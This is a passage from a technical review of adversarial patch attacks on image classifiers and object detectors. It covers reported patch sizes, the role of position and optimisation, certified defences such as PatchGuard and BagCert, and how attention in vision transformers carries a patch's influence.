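*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) comes closer to testing the role of extreme values, though with the object detector Faster R-CNN instead of a classifier. It examines a defence by Yu and colleagues that limits the length of feature vectors inside the network. Average precision is higher when the detector finds people more reliably. At the reference patch size, it was 37.30% without the defence and more than 53.01% with it, against every type of patch tested.

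As patches designed to defeat the defence grew larger, average precision fell quickly. It stayed above 60% with patches designed without regard to the defence, so the larger patches did not succeed just by hiding more of the person. This is consistent with the idea that limiting extreme values forces the attacker to change more features, which requires a larger patch.

### Measured patch sizes

The first universal patches were large. Karmon and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues' patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, and that disguised patches had to cover about 35%. In 2018, Karmon and colleagues reduced the patch size to 2% of the image for Inception v3. The ResNet-50 case study used 3% in 2020.

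In the same year, McCoyd and colleagues needed patches covering 3.2% of the image to succeed half the time against the classifier VGG-16 on Fashion MNIST. Their choice of target classes made the attack demanding, and their training probably also made the networks harder to attack. They had hidden a random square in every training image, so the networks had learned to classify clothes and digits with a region missing.

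Restricting the pattern can increase the required size far more. Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, attacked Inception v3 with patches that had to look like moths. Each of their 50 tasks had a given image and target class, and they counted a task as solved if they found 100 successful patches within 50,000 iterations. They solved at most five tasks with 32×32 patches (1.1% of a 299×299 image) and 49 with 128×128 patches (18%). On the same architecture, Karmon and colleagues reached the target class in 91% of trials with unrestricted patches covering 2% of the image. The methods differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that small patches are effective largely because of patterns that resemble no real object.

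A patch's success depends heavily on its target class. In the universal attacks of Karmon and colleagues, the "baseball" patch succeeded on 98% of trials with banana images and the "volcano" patch on 6%. They suggest that classes with local structure, such as the surface of a baseball, are easier targets than classes that depend on the layout of a whole scene. This would fit the idea that patches act through local features, since a few positions could supply strong evidence for a texture but not for a landscape.

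Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, found a similar spread with five patches, each showing a different object. At 32×32 pixels (2.0% of a 224×224 image), the balloon patch made ResNet-34 choose "balloon" in 81.17% of cases, while the computer keyboard patch succeeded in 0.04%. At 48×48 (4.6%), the keyboard patch succeeded in 68.46% of cases, and at 64×64 (8.2%) all five patches had success rates between 92.97% and 97.82%. Sen and Dasgupta don't say whether or how they optimised the patches, so better-optimised ones might well have succeeded at the smaller sizes.

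Researchers also reuse patches made for other networks. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) optimised ten patches of 50×50 pixels (5% of a 224×224 image) jointly on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, with random shifts and rotations, and tested them on 127 networks. The patches produced their target classes most often on the three networks used to make them. On networks trained to resist adversarial noise, they almost never produced the target class, but they reduced accuracy about as much as on ordinary networks. The size at which a transferred patch works therefore depends strongly on whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer.

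Two studies give newer figures for ResNet-50. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, shrank patches from the ImageNet-Patch set and moved them across the image. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, trained a network to generate patches for a chosen target class. They call their attack black-box, but they train the generator using gradients of the attacked network's output probabilities, and computing those gradients normally requires access to the attacked network's weights.

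| Study | Year | Network | Patch size | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmon and colleagues | 2018 | Inception v3 | 42×42 (2.0%) | Made for one image, unrestricted values, any wrong class | 98% |
| Yakura and colleagues | 2019 | Inception v3 | 32×32 (1.1%) | Moth-like, chosen class, position optimised | 5 of 50 tasks |
| Xiang and colleagues | 2020 | ResNet-50 | 39×39 (3%) | Made for one image, best of five places, any wrong class | 99.9% |
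| McCoyd and colleagues | 2020 | VGG-16, Fashion MNIST | 5×5 (3.2%) | Made for one image, every position, unlikely class | 50% |
| Sen and Dasgupta | 2023 | ResNet-34 | 32×32 (2.0%) | Five patches, class of the object shown | 0.04–81.17% |
| Kazoom and colleagues | 2025 | ResNet-50 | 32×32 (2.0%) | Generated, chosen class, influential place | 97.75% |
| Kimhi and colleagues | 2025 | ResNet-50 | 10×10 (0.2%) | Reused and shrunk, best place, any wrong class | 69–71% |

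For photographs and unrestricted patterns, an attacker who knows the network can change its decision with a patch covering 2% to 3% of the image. The 2025 results suggest that the minimum size is often much smaller. In 2026, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* tested four patch scales on 331 images with object detectors and models that process both images and text. The models' ranking from most to least vulnerable stayed broadly the same at all four scales.

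### The number of free pixels

A larger patch also gives the attacker more pixel values to choose, which could explain the size curve without reference to receptive fields. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied this effect separately in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* by letting an attacker change only d of an image's n colour values, chosen at random, by at most ε each.

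A linear classifier shows what to expect. If its score is w · x + b, the largest change the attacker can cause is ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the d free values. With a random choice, this sum is on average d/n of the sum over all n values. Success should therefore depend on the product

ε · d/n,

so an attacker with half as many free values can make up for it by changing each of them twice as much. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each value, d/n enters as a square root.

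Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet images of 150,528 colour values each. The success curves for different d were almost identical when plotted against ε · d/n. Success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST followed the same rule.

By this rule, small patches should work. An attacker can move each pixel in a patch by about 0.5 on average in whichever direction is needed, so a patch covering 2% of the image should be as strong as noise of 0.01 over the whole image, or about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels. Sen and Dasgupta found that even noise of about one level, computed in a single step, raised ResNet-34's error from 19.10% to 93.56%. A patch covering about 0.8% of the image, or roughly 20×20 pixels, should be as strong as that noise.

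This estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats the network as linear over changes of half the brightness range. Changes that large switch many ReLUs on or off, so the gradients at the original image no longer apply. Godfrey and colleagues also limited each change to ε and scattered the values that could change across the image, whereas the pixels of a patch lie together and can take any value. The rule does agree with the calculation for averaged local scores, where a patch's influence is proportional to its area regardless of the receptive field's width.

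The number of values an attacker can choose independently cannot alone explain a patch's success. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) attacked the person detector YOLOv2 with printed T-shirts. A single large patch on the front kept the detector from finding the wearer in 43% of video frames. He then optimised one small square and repeated it over the whole shirt. Although he could now choose only the values in that square, the success rate rose to 89%. The area covered evidently matters even when much of it repeats the same pattern.

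*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* gives patches of every size a resolution of 300×300 pixels to keep the number of values that the attacker optimises constant. The number that reach the detector may vary, however. If a patch occupies fewer than 300×300 pixels in the photograph, scaling it down merges neighbouring values, so a larger patch still gives the detector more independent pixels.

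### Position

Trying more positions can make a small patch look much stronger. Kimhi and colleagues moved patches across ImageNet images in steps of two pixels and recorded whether any position changed ResNet-50's decision. They give these results for the "plate" and "electric guitar" patches:

| Patch size | "Plate", best position | "Guitar", best position | "Plate", random position | "Guitar", random position |
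|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 (5.0%) | 84% | 94% | 39% | 32% |
| 25×25 (1.2%) | 79% | 82% | 19% | 19% |
| 10×10 (0.2%) | 69% | 71% | not given | not given |

Shrinking the "plate" patch from 50×50 to 25×25 lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points at random positions but only 5 at the best position. Much of the advantage of larger patches at random positions therefore comes from being more likely to cover a vulnerable place.

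The best-position figures need some caution. Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that covering the right detail with any small square would change the class, and thousands of attempts per image are likely to include one that covers it. Without trying a plain square at the same positions, one can't tell how much the adversarial pattern contributes. Kimhi and colleagues also report running the network about 110 million times. Testing every combination of image, patch, size and position would take 19 billion runs, so the results must rest on less than 1% of the combinations.

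The places most vulnerable to a patch are often on the object, but the object's location alone doesn't predict them well. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate segmentation network to place the patch where it covered the most object pixels. This raised the success rate of the 50×50 "plate" patch on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, far below the 84% at the best position. Large parts of the object were not especially vulnerable.

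Position also affects how easily an attacker finds a working pattern. In experiments by Yakura and colleagues, a method that optimised position and pattern together produced all five successes with 32×32 patches, while a method that required the pattern to work at any position produced none. On a road sign classifier with 128×128 patches (25% of a 256×256 image), optimising the position cut the time to find 100 successful patches from about an hour to six minutes.

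### Weak optimisation

A patch can also fail because the attacker's search was poor, as some of Kazoom and colleagues' results suggest. They placed patches at the centre of the image, at random, or in the region that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, identified as most important for a class score. All figures are for making the network predict the class the attacker chose.

| Network | Placement | 32×32 (2.0%) | 64×64 (8.2%) |
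|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Centre | 4.75% | 50.52% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 4.98% | 8.73% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 97.75% | 99.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | Centre | 91.51% | 79.67% |
| DenseNet-121 | Random | 29.46% | 14.62% |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 99.71% | 99.59% |

Against DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, larger patches succeed less often, whether they are placed at the centre or at random. The best possible central patch can't get weaker as it grows, so the drop at the centre must come from how Kazoom and colleagues found their patches.

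The 4.75% for small central patches on ResNet-50 may have a similar cause. Kazoom and colleagues also classified the generated patches on their own, without the photograph. None of the patches made for this setting was classified as the target class, compared with 93.79% of those made for Grad-CAM placement. The generator apparently never learned an effective pattern for the centre, so the low figure is weak evidence about how vulnerable the centre is.

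Niederhut optimised one patch at 30% of the size of the box around a person and another at 20%, then printed each on T-shirts in a large and a small version. This varied the size used in training separately from the size used in the attack.

| Size in training | Size on the shirt | Frames in which the detector missed the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 43% |
| Large | Small | 22% |
| Small | Small | 2% |
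| Small | Large | 0% |

At the same small printed size, the patch trained at the larger size succeeded eleven times as often as the one trained at the smaller size. Niederhut suspects that the optimisation has trouble finding useful gradients for very small patches. If so, published curves exaggerate the disadvantage of small patches, because the optimisation gets worse as the patch shrinks. The experiment had only one wearer and one pattern per training size, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is. It also shows that a larger area isn't enough to make a patch work, since enlarging the poorly optimised pattern didn't make it more effective.

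### Varying the effective field alone

None of these experiments changes only the width of the effective field, and comparisons between finished networks are hard to interpret. Kimhi and colleagues report that the 50×50 "plate" patch, placed at random positions, fools ResNet-18 on 57% of images and ResNet-50 on 39%. The difference could come from ResNet-18's wider effective field, as measured by Kim and colleagues, or from the patch itself, which Pintor and colleagues made using ResNet-18 but not ResNet-50.

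Training can change how often a patch fools a network, even when the architecture stays the same. Kimhi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise. When placed at random positions, the 25×25 "plate" patch (1.2% of the image) fooled this network on 11% of images, compared with 19% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks have the same theoretical receptive field and average their features in the same way. The gap may reflect differences in their effective receptive fields, in how strongly they respond to a given pattern, or in both.

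A direct test could use the two RepLKNets, which differ only in kernel size. An experimenter would train both to similar accuracy, measure their effective fields and total sensitivities, and optimise patches of several sizes separately for each network. If the width of the effective field determines the required patch size, the 13×13 network should need clearly larger patches than the 31×31 network. If the sum over local features determines it, the two networks should need patches of about the same size, provided their total sensitivities are similar.

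A second test would need only one network. The attacker would optimise the same number of pixels, within the same range of values, once as a patch and once scattered over the image. Scattered pixels affect every part of the feature map even when the effective receptive field is narrow. If the patch succeeded about as often as the scattered pixels, its limited reach would not explain its failures.

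## When a small receptive field guarantees a minimum patch size

When each local feature depends on only a small part of the image, a patch leaves most features unchanged. This makes it feasible to prove that a patch is too small to change a decision.

### Why the proof uses the theoretical field

A proof of this kind can treat a feature as safe only if no patch content can change it. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) defines the unsafe features as all positions of the last feature map that could change for some image, some patch content and some network weights. In a convolutional network, these are the positions whose theoretical receptive fields overlap the patch. The definition doesn't involve gradients, so it also covers pixels outside the effective field.

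Pixels near the edge of a receptive field can matter even if their influence is weak. Suppose each position votes for the class with the highest local score, and at one position the correct class leads by 0.001 points. A pixel that can reduce this lead by 0.002 points can change the vote.

A proof can account for how weakly a patch influences a feature by calculating how far the feature's value can move. Interval bound propagation does this by letting every pixel under the patch range from 0 to 1 and computing lower and upper limits for the values in each layer. But it needs a separate pass through the network for every patch position. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, report that the first patch defence of this kind, by Chiang and colleagues, certified at most 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches (2.4% of a 32×32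 image). Its accuracy on images without a patch was 47.8%.

Counting the features a patch can affect is cruder, because it assumes the attacker controls each of them completely, but it takes much less computation and works on ImageNet.

### Counting the features within reach

Many of these proofs use BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet replaces many of the 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which do not widen the receptive field. The number in a network's name is the width of that field in pixels, so each local feature of BagNet-17 depends on a 17×17 region. Brendel and Bethge wanted a network whose decisions are easier to explain, and in BagNet one can trace exactly how much each small region contributes. BagNet-33 had the correct class among its five highest-scoring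 classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

As before, let r be the width of the receptive fields and s their stride. A patch of side p then reaches at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along each axis, so it can change at most w² features in total. A field of width r therefore has the same effect as enlarging the patch by r − 1 pixels.

BagNet has a stride of 8. For a 32×32 patch (2% of a 224×224 image), the formula gives:

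| Network | Features reached per side | Features reached | Features in total | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 5 | 25 | 729 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 6 | 36 | 676 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 8 | 64 | 576 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 7 | 49 | 49 | 100% |

A single pixel can affect every local feature of ResNet-50, so counting the features a patch can affect can't guarantee any minimum patch size for this network. This doesn't mean that a one-pixel patch would usually fool it.

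### Why a small field is not enough

A small receptive field limits how many features the attacker can change, but a few extreme scores can still decide a plain average. In BagNet-17, a 32×32 patch can affect 36 positions and can't reach the other 640. If the right class leads by 5 points at each of those 640, the attacker needs a wrong class to lead by an average of more than 89 points at the 36. A lead of more than 3,200 points at just one of the 36 is also enough if the other 35 are neutral.

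In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues tested this case by setting BagNet-17's negative local scores to zero and summing the positive ones without an upper limit. The network classified 95.5% of ImageNette images correctly, but the researchers couldn't certify any of those images against a patch covering 2% of the image. A guarantee needs a safer way to combine local scores as well as a small receptive field. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) lists clipping, masking and majority voting as options, and uses classifiers protected in this way to guard object detectors.

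Clipped BagNet, a 2020 defence by Zhang and colleagues, limits every local score by replacing a score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. A score of 89 becomes 0.998 and a score of 3,200 becomes almost exactly 1, so an extreme score has hardly any advantage over a high one.

The limit leads directly to a proof. At any position within the patch's reach, the right class gets at least −1 and a wrong class at most 1, so the wrong class leads by at most 2. Across all w² positions, it leads by at most 2w². Let the margin be the right class's lead over its strongest rival, summed over the positions that the patch can't reach. If

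margin > 2w²,

no patch at that place can change the decision. For BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, the margin has to exceed 72.

### The guaranteed patch size

Solving the formula for p gives the largest patch that reaches no more than w features per side:

p ≤ s · w − r + 1.

The guaranteed size for an image is the largest w for which 2w² is below the margin. If the margin is 100 for every patch position, w is 7, since 2 · 7² = 98 and 2 · 8² = 128.

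Each position outside the patch's reach can add at most 2 points to the margin, so the margin can exceed 2w² only if the patch reaches fewer than half of all positions. This limit holds even if every unaffected position classifies the image perfectly.

| Network | Guaranteed size at a margin of 100 | Guaranteed size at the largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 48×48 (4.6%) | 144×144 (41%) |
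| BagNet-17 | 40×40 (3.2%) | 128×128 (33%) |
| BagNet-33 | 24×24 (1.1%) | 96×96 (18%) |

These sizes are lower bounds on the minimum patch size. At a fixed margin and stride, widening the receptive field by one pixel lowers the bound on the patch's side length by one pixel.

In real networks, however, the margin changes with the size of the receptive field. A region of 33×33 pixels is more likely to show something recognisable than one of 9×9, so more positions support the right class. Xiang and colleagues measured a related effect on ImageNette by limiting the local scores to the range from 0 to 5. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for ResNet-50, 3.1 for BagNet-33, 8.0 for BagNet-17 and 18.7 for BagNet-9. They explain that networks with small fields predict the right class at few positions, which need very high scores to outweigh the rest. Limiting the scores prevents this. The comparison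 at a margin of 100 is therefore too favourable to BagNet-9, which would usually have a smaller margin than BagNet-33 on the same image.

Clipped BagNet's guarantees are modest in practice. Against patches covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 60.9% on ImageNette and 7.1% on ImageNet.

### Voting on pieces of the image

Levine and Feizi's de-randomized smoothing limits which pixels can affect each local prediction without changing the network. It keeps one square block or one column of the image, replaces all other pixels with a value that no real colour can have, and classifies the result with an ordinary network. The method repeats this for every position of the block or column and chooses the class with the most votes. The network's receptive field can be any size, because the pixels outside the block or column have already been replaced in its input.

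Earlier smoothing methods kept scattered pixels chosen at random. There are too many possible selections to test them all, so those methods had to estimate the vote from samples. An image has few enough blocks or columns to test every one, which makes the result exact. Keeping neighbouring pixels also makes each vote less likely to include part of the patch. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block does so 25% of the time.

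A patch of side p touches (p + b − 1)² blocks of side b, which is the earlier formula with a stride of 1, but only p + b − 1 columns of width b. Each affected vote can move from the leading class to its rival, which reduces the lead by two. The decision is therefore safe if the lead is more than twice the number of affected votes.

Levine and Feizi obtained their best certified accuracies with columns. Xiang and colleagues used columns 25 pixels wide on 299×299 ImageNet images. A 42×42 patch (2% of the image) touches 66 of the 299 columns, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 132 votes. Xiang and colleagues certified 14.0% of the images, close to the 13.9% that Levine and Feizi report.

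With columns, the guarantee depends on the patch's width, not its area. A strip 5 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image touches no more columns than a 5×5 patch. But in a 32×32 image with columns 4 pixels wide, a strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 columns. A guarantee would require a lead of more than 54 votes, but there are only 32 columns. When Metzen and Yatsura tested flat patches with a total of 24 pixels, the certified accuracy of column voting fell almost to zero for some of them. A guarantee for square patches of a given area therefore gives little assurance about other shapes, and an attacker has no reason to prefer squares.

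Computing each vote separately is also slow. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per ImageNette image for column voting, compared with 12 milliseconds for BagNet-17, which computes all its local scores in one pass.

### BagCert

Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert combines voting with a network that has a small receptive field. Their CIFAR-10 network has an initial layer and eight blocks. Three of these nine parts use 3×3 kernels and the others use only 1×1 kernels, which gives a 7×7 receptive field. A step function then turns each local score into 0 or 1, separately for each class.

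Metzen and Yatsura also tightened the proof. The rule that the lead must exceed twice the number of affected votes assumes that all those votes supported the right class before the attack, but votes that were already wrong can't do further damage. They therefore count only the lead at positions the patch can't reach and require it to exceed w² for every possible patch position.

Xiang and colleagues give an example with 11 votes in a row, where C is a correct vote and W a vote for the same wrong class:

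C C W C C W C C W C C

The right class leads by 8 votes to 3. If a patch can change three neighbouring votes, the simple rule requires a lead of more than 6, so it can't certify the image. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct votes, and the right class still wins by 6 to 5.

BagCert's ImageNet network has a 17×17 receptive field and a stride of 4. A 32×32 patch can affect 144 of its 3,136 positions, so the right class needs a lead of more than 288 votes under the simple rule, or more than 144 at the unaffected positions under the tighter one. For the same trained network, the tighter rule raises certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%. This gain comes entirely from a better proof, so certified sizes can be well below the actual minimum patch size.

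Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network to produce the lead that the proof requires. The step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop training, so they substituted the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve. The training objective rewards a larger lead only up to a chosen limit. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and certified 60% of images against 5×5 patches. The same network certified 9.8% of images against 10×10 patches, and its certified accuracy was at least 40% against 24-pixel rectangles of any proportions.

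### Removing the strongest region

Voting and clipping leave the altered features in place and limit their effect. PatchGuard instead tries to remove them, using the fact that they all lie within one w×w window of the feature map. For each class, it does the following:

1. It sets negative local scores to zero.
2. It adds up the scores inside every possible w×w window and finds the window with the highest sum.
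3. It removes that window and adds up the remaining scores.

The class with the highest remaining sum wins.

To see why this works, consider a wrong class. Let t be the sum of its scores outside the attacker's window, e the sum inside that window, and e′ the sum inside the window that PatchGuard removes. PatchGuard removes the strongest window, so e′ is at least as large as e. The remaining sum is

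t + e − e′ ≤ t.

However high the attacker pushes the scores, the wrong class can't end up with more evidence than it already had outside the patch's reach.

The attacker can also weaken the right class. In the worst case, the patch sets all of that class's scores in its window to zero, and PatchGuard then removes the strongest of the remaining windows, so the right class loses two windows of evidence. Xiang and colleagues certify an image if the right class would still win after this loss for every possible patch position. With BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, this requires checking 441 window positions.

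Removing a window of features barely affects accuracy on ordinary images. When Xiang and colleagues removed each possible 6×6 window in turn from BagNet-17's feature maps on ImageNette, average accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. With masking, they certified 86.7% of the images against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with none when they just added up the positive scores. Against patches covering 3%, they certified 83.0%, whereas their attack with patches of that size had changed nearly all of ResNet-50's decisions.

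ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder. For patches covering 1% of the image, PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 55.1% and a certified accuracy of 32.3%. Certified accuracy fell to 26.0% for 2% patches and 19.7% for 3% patches. Many of the failures involve only a few closely competing classes. Xiang and colleagues could prove that the right class stays among the top five for 54.8% of the images with a 1% patch.

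Part of PatchGuard's advantage comes from its training. After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues train BagNet further while hiding the region with the most evidence for the right class, so the network has to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. They also report results without this step, so its contribution can be measured separately.

| Certified accuracy | ImageNette, 2% | ImageNet, 2% | CIFAR-10, 2.4% |
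|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 60.9% | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| Masking, ordinary training | 83.8% | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Masking, additional training | 86.7% | 26.0% | 47.3% |

On ImageNette, nearly all of the improvement over Clipped BagNet remains with ordinary training, but on ImageNet the additional training accounts for about two thirds of it. Aggregation and training therefore have a large effect on the minimum patch size a defender can guarantee, even when the receptive field stays the same. The guaranteed sizes are proven lower bounds, so they don't show how much larger a patch an actual attack would need.

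### What happens above the stated size

PatchGuard's guarantee can fail when a patch is just one pixel wider than the mask window was sized for. A 6×6 window on BagNet-17's feature map covers patches up to 8 · 6 − 17 + 1 = 32 pixels wide. A 33×33 patch can reach a 7×7 square of features. The attacker could put extremely high scores at two opposite corners of that square, and a 6×6 window can remove only one of them. For this reason, *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantees brittle. With clipping or voting, the proof stops holding at a different patch size for each image, so certified accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows.

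The defender can avoid the problem by choosing a larger window than necessary. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues used windows designed for patches covering 4.5% of the image. Certified accuracy against 3% patches was 81.8%, only 1.2 points lower than with windows designed for 3% patches, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

With windows of the right size, BagNet-17 had a certified accuracy of 50.7% against much larger patches of 96×96 pixels (18% of the image). At 192×192 pixels (73%), a patch reaches every feature and PatchGuard does no better than guessing. Patches of these sizes also create a problem that doesn't come from the network, since even a 96×96 patch can hide the entire object.

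### Why the smallest field is not always the best

A small receptive field reduces accuracy because each feature is computed from less of the image. A region of 17×17 pixels might show fur or the edge of a wheel, but not how the parts of an animal or a car fit together. Averaging can't recover this arrangement because it ignores where the features are. *PatchGuard* reports that, without a defence, ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly and BagNet-17 classifies 56.5%.

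Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, since an image counts as certified only if the network classifies it correctly. A narrower field therefore brings stronger proofs for fewer correctly classified images. On ImageNette, the middle width gives the best result, though its lead over BagNet-33 is small:

| Network | Clean accuracy, set up for 3% patches | Certified at 1% | Certified at 2% | Certified at 3% |
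|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 91.5% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

At 3%, the gap between clean and certified accuracy is 14.2 points for BagNet-33, 11.8 for BagNet-17 and 11.7 for BagNet-9. Reducing the receptive field from 33 to 17 pixels narrows the gap by 2.4 points, which is more than the drop in clean accuracy. Reducing it from 17 to 9 pixels narrows the gap by only 0.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 3.3 points.

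The best width also depends on the size of the patch. Xiang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 192×192 pixels, scaled the patches to match and repeated the comparison:

| Network | Certified at 0.4% | Certified at 2.4% | Certified at 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-17 | 63.8% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 62.4% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

BagNet-17 does best against the smallest patches, but BagNet-9 does better against larger ones, even though BagNet-9's clean accuracy is about 8 points lower. Against 6.2% patches, BagNet-9 certifies nearly twice as many images as BagNet-33. Narrow receptive fields are therefore worth the lost accuracy mainly when the defender expects large patches.

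### Later results

By 2023, other defences had clearly overtaken these early ones. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues compared them on ImageNet, with a single square patch covering 2% of the image:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
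| PATCHCURE with BagNet-45 | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| PATCHCURE with BagNet-33 | 70.8% | 42.2% |
| PATCHCURE with BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% |

PATCHCURE with BagNet-17 certifies 18.1 percentage points more images than PatchGuard, although both have 17×17 receptive fields. Much of the early loss of accuracy came from training. A newer training method raised the accuracy of BagNet-17 without a defence from 56.5% to 67.3%. The feature-masking procedure also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each improvement contributed to the 18.1-point gain.

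Among the three PATCHCURE versions, those with wider receptive fields again have higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. PatchCleanser gets the best results on both measures. It can use an ordinary network with a wide receptive field because it hides parts of the input image instead of limiting what each feature depends on. A small receptive field is therefore only one way to guarantee a minimum patch size.

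## How attention carries a patch's influence

The guarantees for convolutional networks depend on local features that a patch can't affect. A vision transformer with global attention has no such features, because a single attention step connects every token to every other. The effect of an adversarial patch therefore depends on how much attention weight the tokens under it receive and what those tokens contribute.

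### One attention head

An attention head multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In the base model, a token has 768 entries and each layer has 12 heads, so these vectors have 64 entries each. To update token i, the head compares its query with the key of every token j and computes an attention score,

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

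where d is the length of the vectors, here 64. The softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)).

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j). The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token.

The attention sum covers all 197 tokens, unlike the sum in a convolution, so a distant square has less influence only if the network has learned to give nearby squares more weight. Attention weights also depend on the image, whereas a kernel's weights are fixed after training. An adversarial patch changes the key of the token it covers, which changes that token's weight in every other token's sum.

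An attacker can therefore use the patch to change its token's value while leaving the attention weights roughly unchanged, much as a patch would change a local feature in a convolutional network. The patch can also change the token's key, so that other tokens attend more to the patch and less to the rest of the image.

### How much weight one token can take

Suppose one of the 197 tokens has an attention score that exceeds all the others by g, and the others are equal. Its attention weight is

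exp(g) / (exp(g) + 196).

| Lead in attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1.4 | 2% |
| 3.1 | 10% |
| 5.3 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

In a network that averages a 7×7 feature map, every position has a fixed weight of 1/49, or about 2%, regardless of the image. In an attention head, a token exceeds 2% when its score leads the others by 1.4. With a lead of 9.9, it leaves the other 196 tokens to share 1% of the weight, so almost nothing from the rest of the image gets through that head. A patch can't suppress the other positions this way in an averaging network, because each keeps its full 1/49 weight.

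A lead of 5.3 doesn't require an extreme key. If every entry of the query equals 1, the key needs to be larger by only 0.66 in each of its 64 entries, because the differences add up.

The number of tokens has little effect on the lead a patch needs. Going from a 224×224 image to a 384×384 one, which gives 577 tokens, cuts the share of the image that a 16×16 patch covers to a third, but raises the lead needed for half the weight only from 5.3 to 6.4. For the same reason, making the patch larger lowers the required lead only a little. On a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch that lines up with the grid covers four tokens, which together take half the weight if each has a lead of 3.9.

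### What still limits the patch

These figures describe a single head and assume that the patch can produce the necessary lead. Before each attention step, a vision transformer normalises every token by centring its entries and scaling them to a fixed spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. A patch therefore can't gain attention just by making its token's vector longer. With the network's weights fixed, normalisation caps every attention score, though the cap may be far above what an attacker needs.

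Normalisation also limits a head's output. The output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. A patch that takes 99% of the weight brings the output close to its own value but can't push it any further.

A skip connection then adds this output to the token's existing vector. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the ratio of the existing vector's length to the output's length, and found it was much higher in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50. In the first half of the transformer, the class token passed mainly through the skip connections, while the image tokens changed a good deal. In the second half, the class token changed a good deal and the image tokens passed mainly through the skip connections. A patch would therefore probably achieve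 little by capturing the class token's attention in an early layer. It is more likely to succeed by altering other image tokens first, or by attracting the class token's attention in later layers.

The base model also has 144 heads across its 12 layers. A patch that takes over one head changes 64 of the 768 entries that the layer's heads produce together, and the other heads may still carry enough evidence for the right class.

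### Why there is no general bound

A network's weights alone can bound a patch's effect if they give a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Convolutional networks with ReLUs have such a constant, and multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper bound on it. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs can take any value.

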